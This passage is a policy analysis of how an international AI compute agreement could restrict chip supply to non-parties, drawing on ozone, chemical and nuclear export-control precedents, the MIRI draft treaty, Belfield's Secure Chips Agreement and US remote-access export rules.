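The Montreal Protocol began with 24 signatory states and the European Community. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and it now has 198 parties, so no state is left outside for the original bans to affect. Neither the nuclear nor the chemical treaty has universal membership. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade measures were central to the protocol's success, because once enough countries had joined, staying outside meant losing most of the world market.

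The timing fits his argument but also fits other explanations. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, before the export ban took effect, but both had refused to join until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for developing countries' conversion to other chemicals. Chemical companies had also found substitutes, some of which they could sell at a higher price. A government in 1992 could have joined to keep its export markets, to receive money or because switching no longer cost much, and these reasons are hard to separate.

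South Korea is a better test of the trade threat because it had growing exports of refrigerators and air-conditioned cars and has not drawn on the fund. It joined in February 1992, the year before the parties closed their markets to such products from non-parties. The trade threat looks like the main reason it joined, although foreign pressure and its wish to behave as an industrial country may have contributed.

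The ozone bans also threatened outside states' access to refrigerators, which almost every state bought. The nuclear rules threatened only states that wanted reactors, so a state with no nuclear industry could ignore the Nuclear Suppliers Group for decades.

### Four designs

These rules follow four designs, and some regimes combine them. They differ mainly in what a non-party has to do to keep trading.

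| Design | Where it applies | How a non-party can keep buying | What suppliers have to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Schedule 1 chemicals, from 1997 | Only by joining | That the recipient is not a party |
| Delayed ban | Schedule 2 chemicals, from 2000; CFC exports, from 1993 | By joining before the date, or for ozone by proving that it complies | The same, after the date |
| Supply on condition of inspection | Nuclear material and equipment | By admitting inspectors | That inspectors have access and find nothing wrong |
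| Certificate | Schedule 3 chemicals | By promising in writing | That a government has signed the promise |

A total ban is simple to apply because an exporter only needs a current list of parties. It suits goods with almost no legitimate buyers outside the agreement. A total ban on widely used goods would punish many states merely for not joining, including those that can't join, such as Taiwan.

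A delayed ban puts pressure on governments before it does any harm, and gives companies on both sides a date to prepare for and a reason to lobby. The American chemical industry and perhaps South Korea responded to the date rather than to the ban itself. But a non-party can stockpile in the meantime. Stockpiling matters little for a chemical that a factory uses up within months, and much more for equipment that lasts for years.

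A certificate costs little and keeps trade moving, and it may be the only practical choice for a chemical that industry uses in thousands of tonnes. But it depends on the signing government's honesty. The other parties learn about a false certificate only if someone in the country tells them or the chemical turns up in a weapon.

Supplying goods on condition of inspection comes closest to showing suppliers how the recipient uses them, and it gives a state that can't or won't join a lawful way to buy. Its strength depends on how much inspectors may see. Under Article III.2 they see what the supplier sold and what is produced with it, while under the 1992 rule they see all the recipient's peaceful nuclear work. In 2008 the suppliers returned India to something close to the Article III.2 rule, with extra promises attached, because the 1992 rule had kept their companies out of a large market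 without persuading India to accept it.

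## Would a ban on supplying chips to non-parties close the gap?

A supply ban would slowly reduce the computing power available outside a compute agreement. It would not stop the example run, because the developer uses 400 chips that are already in the host state and needs them for only 35 days. To close the gap, the parties would also need rules on where their own developers may train and on how foreign data centres may use the chips they already have.

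### Three proposals

Article VI of the MIRI draft lets a party sell or transfer AI chips only with the approval of the Coalition Technical Body. This body would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales of chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties. Even between parties, each transfer of these machines needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Article VI also requires approval before a party sends a non-party advanced chips that are not AI chips. Read literally, this could include the processors in phones.

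*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge (written in 2024, published in 2025), proposes a narrower Secure Chips Agreement. An international AI agency would set safeguards, and members would refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state could start buying again once it complied. Belfield would build up to this in stages, starting with a register of chips that needs reports from only six companies. Members would then record who holds each chip, so that the last recorded holder is responsible if it goes missing. They would next add security features to new chips, and only then withhold chips from states outside the scheme. The controls would cover fewer than 1% of all high-end chips. Belfield worries most about a country setting itself up as a "compute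 haven", similar to a tax haven, which fairly describes the host state in the example.

A third proposal would start without the United States or China. Middle powers would form a coalition that would take effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise in agreed steps, up to economic isolation, as an outsider pursued more dangerous AI research.

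The 20% thresholds measure economic weight, not control over chips. A coalition could meet them without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which supply most of the machines, memory and processors that AI chips need. Such a coalition could refuse to buy foreign AI services but would have few chips to withhold. With those four members it could withhold much more, although the United States also has some control over much of the same supply chain.

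### The four designs applied to chips

A total ban, like the one on the most dangerous chemicals, would be a problem if Taiwan could not join the agreement. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, so a ban without exceptions would require the Netherlands to stop ASML from supplying the factories that produce most of the world's AI chips. To avoid this, an agreement would have to treat Taiwan as a party for trade purposes if Taiwan admitted inspectors. The MIRI draft's presumption of refusal would allow this, since the inspectorate may still approve a sale, but the draft has no criteria for approval.

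A delayed ban would give governments time to join, but it would also let non-parties stock up on chips that last for years. A compute agreement should therefore freeze sales to non-parties from the day it is signed, even if its other rules start later.

A certificate of peaceful use is the weakest design for chips, because the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. The host government can't see which jobs the chips run, so it couldn't check that its promise was being kept, and in the example run it may not want to check.

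The best approach for chips is to supply them on condition of inspection, which is close to Belfield's scheme. But if inspectors may check only the chips that parties supplied, the host could train on other chips elsewhere in the country. Suppliers would therefore have to insist on access to every large cluster in the country, following the model of the nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule.

### Can a partial coalition be enough?

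In November 2025, MIRI argued that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" for its agreement because the coalition would control the supply of new chips while the existing chips outside it wore out. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would monitor chips inside the coalition, and the parties' citizens and companies would be barred from helping outsiders with banned research. The coalition would use intelligence agencies and, if necessary, force against any projects that remained.

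The claim about supply is strong if both the United States and China join. MIRI thinks it would then be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the industry's concentration supports this. The claim would be much weaker without China, which already makes some notable AI chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against treating American chips as a permanent chokepoint for AI. It also describes chip smuggling as reportedly widespread, with alleged grey markets in Malaysia and Singapore. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small. Neither judgement is much help in assessing a run as small as the example, which needs 400 chips from a world total of about 20 million.

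The claim that non-parties' stock of chips will shrink is weaker. MIRI expects chips to break down and become obsolete but gives no rate. Scher and colleagues put their life cycle at "only a few years", and large American cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. In a 2025 dataset from Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the performance of large AI clusters and China had 15%, although the dataset covered only a minority of the world's capacity. If non-parties held just 1% of the 20 million chips, or 200,000, and lost half of them every year, they would still have about 6,000 after five years, fifteen times as many as the example run uses abroad.

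Obsolescence would do even less to close the gap. Belfield argues that stockpiling chips is hard because a company with old chips can't compete with the leading developers. But a compute agreement would hold the leading developers to a ceiling, which is a fixed number of FLOP. An H100 that still works in 2030 will perform as many FLOP per second as it does today, so it will be just as useful for exceeding the ceiling, although newer chips will do the same work with less electricity.

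Better algorithms could also offset the loss of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, outsiders who lost half their chips each year could still train more capable models each year, because their effective compute would grow by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The draft includes research restrictions meant to slow this progress, but they don't cover researchers in non-parties who have no ties to a party. MIRI accepts that these researchers could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks this would take many years.

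Finally, MIRI suggests encouraging outsiders to join by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters, with technical help and shared costs for poorer countries, and by blocking AI services from states that refuse. But it notes that smaller states may not want to help pay for monitoring, and that companies outside the agreement can undercut those that have to comply with it, which gives companies in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining.

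An import ban on AI services would hardly affect a split run, because the developer is a company of the directing state and sells the finished model at home as a domestic product. Customs officers also could not tell from a model file where the training took place.

MIRI's argument therefore works best against an outsider that wants to build a frontier model by itself, which takes a large supply of chips. It is less convincing against a party that cheats with a small amount of foreign compute. MIRI lists this danger among the problems with non-parties, noting that party states could secretly work with them and move research to unmonitored places. The useful measures against this kind of cheating are those that bind the party itself.

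### What a sales ban misses

Article VI does not cover chips that are already abroad when the agreement starts. The parties can't take them back, but they could refuse spare parts, repairs, software updates and future orders to any data centre that keeps inspectors out. An uninspected site would then decline slowly instead of shutting down immediately. Its existing software would keep running, so these measures would probably not interrupt a 35-day run.

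Article VI binds only the parties, so the ban also doesn't cover chips made by non-parties. The article's control on chipmaking machines helps, but a new factory also needs memory chips, design software and engineers to service the machines, and the rule should cover these too. If a country with a working chip industry stays out, restricting supply will have little effect on its customers, and the agreement will have to rely on forbidding the parties' developers to use that country's uninspected computers.

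A party's company could ship its own chips to its own data centre in the host state, without selling them to anyone. Article V's notice and approval requirements for transfers would seem to cover this. But the presumption of refusal in Article VI applies to transfers to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State", and a foreign branch of a party's company may not count as a separate entity. Defining a transfer as any movement of chips across a border, including a loan, a lease or a move within one company, would settle the matter. A company might also claim that its chips are abroad only temporarily, so the definition should have no exception for short stays.

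When a developer rents capacity from a cloud company in a non-party, no chip moves, so only a rule on use can deal with this. The rule proposed earlier for Article V would do so by forbidding parties to use uninspected foreign machines for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Suppliers could also sell chips only to cloud companies that agree not to rent them to a party's developer for such runs. This condition works only if suppliers still have chips to sell to the cloud company, whereas the Article V rule works even if all the company's chips came from outside the agreement.

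Neither version of Article VI's ban covers smuggling. Addressing it would require a record of who holds each chip and perhaps the location checks described earlier.

### What American controls show

The United States already has experience with rented compute under its chip export controls, which show how developers behave when a rule covers chips but not the computing done on them. Unlike a treaty, the controls are one state's measures, aimed mainly at China, and they don't limit how much compute an American company may use to train a model.

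Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* describes a Wall Street Journal report about INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that got access to about 2,300 NVIDIA chips in Indonesia, of a kind barred from sale to China, under a contract worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after it had found the Chinese customer. Even if each were no faster than an H100, 2,300 chips running at the rate in the example would pass 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. The article also mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their language models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

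The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the rule did not expressly mention computing services, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips. Sales records give only a rough idea of where the chips went, because a billing address isn't necessarily where the chips are. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the share of NVIDIA's revenue billed to customers with Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the controls began, and that the company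 stopped publishing the figure in July 2025.

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited where companies could place their chips. It sorted countries into groups and offered trusted companies a general approval to build data centres abroad. An American company with this approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and a group of close allies combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

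These limits are the closest thing to a rule on a company's own chips abroad, but a compute agreement could not copy them unchanged, because a small share of a large company's chips is still a large number. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have placed 7,000 in a single country, enough for about 10^25 FLOP in 35 days, ten times the MIRI ceiling. An agreement would instead need a very low limit on the number of uninspected chips.

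The replacement rule came on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop anyone getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to access by companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and by companies whose ultimate parent is there. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

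Several features of the rule would be useful in a compute agreement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", so a provider can't avoid it by splitting one job between sites. A data centre also needs a licence to start serving a covered customer, even long after buying the chips. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter has to resolve the problem before the sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A customer can't avoid the rule by using a local subsidiary, because coverage depends on the ultimate parent company.

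The threshold is too high for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The 400 foreign chips in the example are about half the threshold, and 750 chips at one site would pass the ceiling in about a month. The 600 home chips and the 400 abroad would together exceed the threshold if the two sites counted as linked. But the rule describes linked facilities as ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and two sites that average their copies of a model every hundred steps may not qualify.

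The rule also has an exception that would defeat a compute agreement. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. That makes sense for a policy aimed at China. But under an agreement that bound the United States, American developers would be among those most able to place part of a run abroad, so the exemption would cover the companies it was most important to restrict.

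The legal basis of the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a change in the law, apparently because it believed it lacked the authority. The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled goods in the same way as exports. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

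NVIDIA reportedly told customers that it would not sell chips to anyone who rented more than half of their capacity to Chinese companies. A provider with 10,000 chips could still rent 5,000 of them to Chinese companies under this limit. Suppliers' own policies can't replace a rule, because a supplier loses sales by tightening its policy.

The parties to a compute agreement should expect a similar sequence, with developers renting computing abroad soon after the limits take effect and governments then arguing about whether the original wording covers it. In the American case, BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited these services all along, which surprised many of the companies concerned. An agreement that mentioned rented computing from the start would avoid that argument.

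### Costs and resentment outside the agreement

Most buyers of AI chips do not train models anywhere near the ceiling. A hospital group or a bank in a non-party may want a few dozen chips to run existing models, and a ban would deny them those chips because their government had not joined. MIRI answers that such countries can join, or rent computing power inside the coalition, where inspectors can monitor its use. Scher and colleagues allow this remote access in their draft but note that the parties could later withdraw it, or bar outsiders from using AI models over the internet.

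Countries that depend on a foreign supplier for AI have recent reason to worry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes a US directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US lifted the controls. A government may therefore prefer owning its machines, even old ones, to relying on a coalition that can cut it off.

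The agreement would also look exclusive. Belfield expects it to draw the criticism that developing countries have long made of the nuclear treaty, that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that could object. The MIRI draft is easy to criticize on these grounds because its Executive Council at first consists of the two countries with the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power lies, which is accurate but unlikely to persuade a state that has no vote on whether it may buy chips.

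An agreement could reduce the burden on non-parties by restricting fewer goods. The Secure Chips Agreement would leave almost all computer chips unrestricted, while Article VI of the MIRI draft also requires approval for supplying non-parties with other advanced chips. Dropping that requirement would remove much of the burden. It would also make evasion somewhat easier, since developers could try to train on large numbers of ordinary processors, but these are far less efficient for training.

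### Trade law

Most non-parties would be members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid export bans and unequal treatment of members. The parties would probably rely on the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which has specific provisions for nuclear materials and arms but none for computer chips. They would have to show that the goods supply a military establishment, that there is a war or "other emergency in international relations", or that they are carrying out obligations under the United Nations Charter. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency exists rather than accept a government's word for it.

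A UN Security Council resolution requiring the controls would give the parties the firmest legal ground. The United States and China both have vetoes, so a resolution would be realistic only for an agreement that both supported. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, but the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. Trade law would therefore cause the parties embarrassment and delay more than it would stop them, unless a non-party retaliated with trade measures of its own.

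### Rival chip industries

Restrictions give outsiders a reason to make their own chips. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American controls strengthened Beijing's belief that it must not depend on another power in any field critical to its security. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* similarly warns that the 2025 framework could push countries in the middle group towards a separate set of AI technology, and so away from American influence.

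How serious this is depends on who joins. If China joins, the agreement would include the country best placed to build a rival chip industry, and the remaining non-parties would start far behind. A small state could not replicate the work of ASML or TSMC quickly enough to be useful. If China stays out, a ban would encourage it to supply other non-parties, and each new customer would give its industry more money to improve. The middle-power proposal is the most exposed to this risk because it would begin without either of the two largest AI powers.

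Buyers also have less reason to spend billions on a chip factory if the ban lets them regain access by admitting inspectors. They still have some reason to build one, because a government may fear that suppliers will change the terms.

### Protective actions

Article XII of the MIRI draft covers projects that trade restrictions fail to stop. If there is credible evidence that a state or another actor is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits, any party may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These are a last resort, and outside emergencies the party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting party must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the Executive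 Council reviews the action. According to MIRI, Article I does not oblige parties to enforce the ban on non-signatories, but it does require them to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures".

The article applies to non-parties as well as parties. A non-party has not accepted the ceiling, so a strike on its data centre would need a justification outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", but training a model is hard to describe as one. Many governments reject pre-emptive strikes even against military threats. A promise among the parties not to retaliate would not bind the host state or its allies.

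The example run uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than DeepSeek-R1 used, so a strike would destroy machines to stop a model smaller than ones that anyone can already download. The host state's cloud company may not know what its customer is doing. The directing state can end the run by ordering its own developer to stop, so force against the host would rarely be necessary. Article XI offers more suitable responses, including extra monitoring, a demand that the directing state give up hardware, and sanctions against it.

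The threat might still deter a country from offering its data centres for forbidden runs, but it might equally persuade a government that the agreement endangers it and that it needs friends and hidden sites. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world deals with such states. Other countries sanctioned North Korea heavily after it left the nuclear treaty, but it kept its weapons.

### Supplying states that accept inspection

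A non-party that admits inspectors removes most of the reason for denying it chips. The parties could replace the presumption of refusal with a condition:

> No Party shall sell, lease, move or service AI chips for use in a non-Party state unless that state has declared all covered chip clusters in its territory, admits inspectors to them on the terms of this Agreement, and prevents their use for runs above the Strict Threshold.

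A host state that accepted this arrangement would get chips, repairs and customers. Developers from party states could lawfully use its data centres for permitted runs, because inspectors could check the foreign part of the work. In the example, inspectors would see 400 chips training a model and could compare that work with what the 600 chips at home were doing. A government that refused would lose new supplies from the parties and many potential customers, but it could keep the machines it had.

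The arrangement would give a state most of the commercial benefits of membership without the research restrictions, which Scher and colleagues consider essential. A state could use the chips for lawful work while its scientists developed better training methods. The parties would have to decide whether to make supply depend on the research rules too. Adding that condition would bring the terms close to full membership and deter some of the states that the offer was meant to attract.

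The parties would also come under pressure to make exceptions. Nuclear suppliers relaxed their inspection rule for India in 2008 largely for commercial and political reasons, and a country with cheap electricity and a large AI market would have similar appeal. The agreement could make exceptions harder by requiring every party to suspend supplies automatically when inspectors lose access, and to resume them only after a vote. Under the MIRI draft, one member of the Executive Council could then keep supplies suspended to punish a country for unrelated reasons. A majority vote among a wider group of parties would be safer, although the United States and China may not accept it.

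The host would also have to be willing to accept inspections. Foreign inspectors in a commercial data centre could learn about customers who have nothing to do with AI training, and the host government might suspect the inspectors of spying. The MIRI draft allows less physical access and more technical monitoring at sensitive sites, and the same terms could apply to non-parties. But a host that attracts business by keeping inspectors out would probably refuse any version, and parties would then have to rely on their control over their own developers to keep training runs out of that state.
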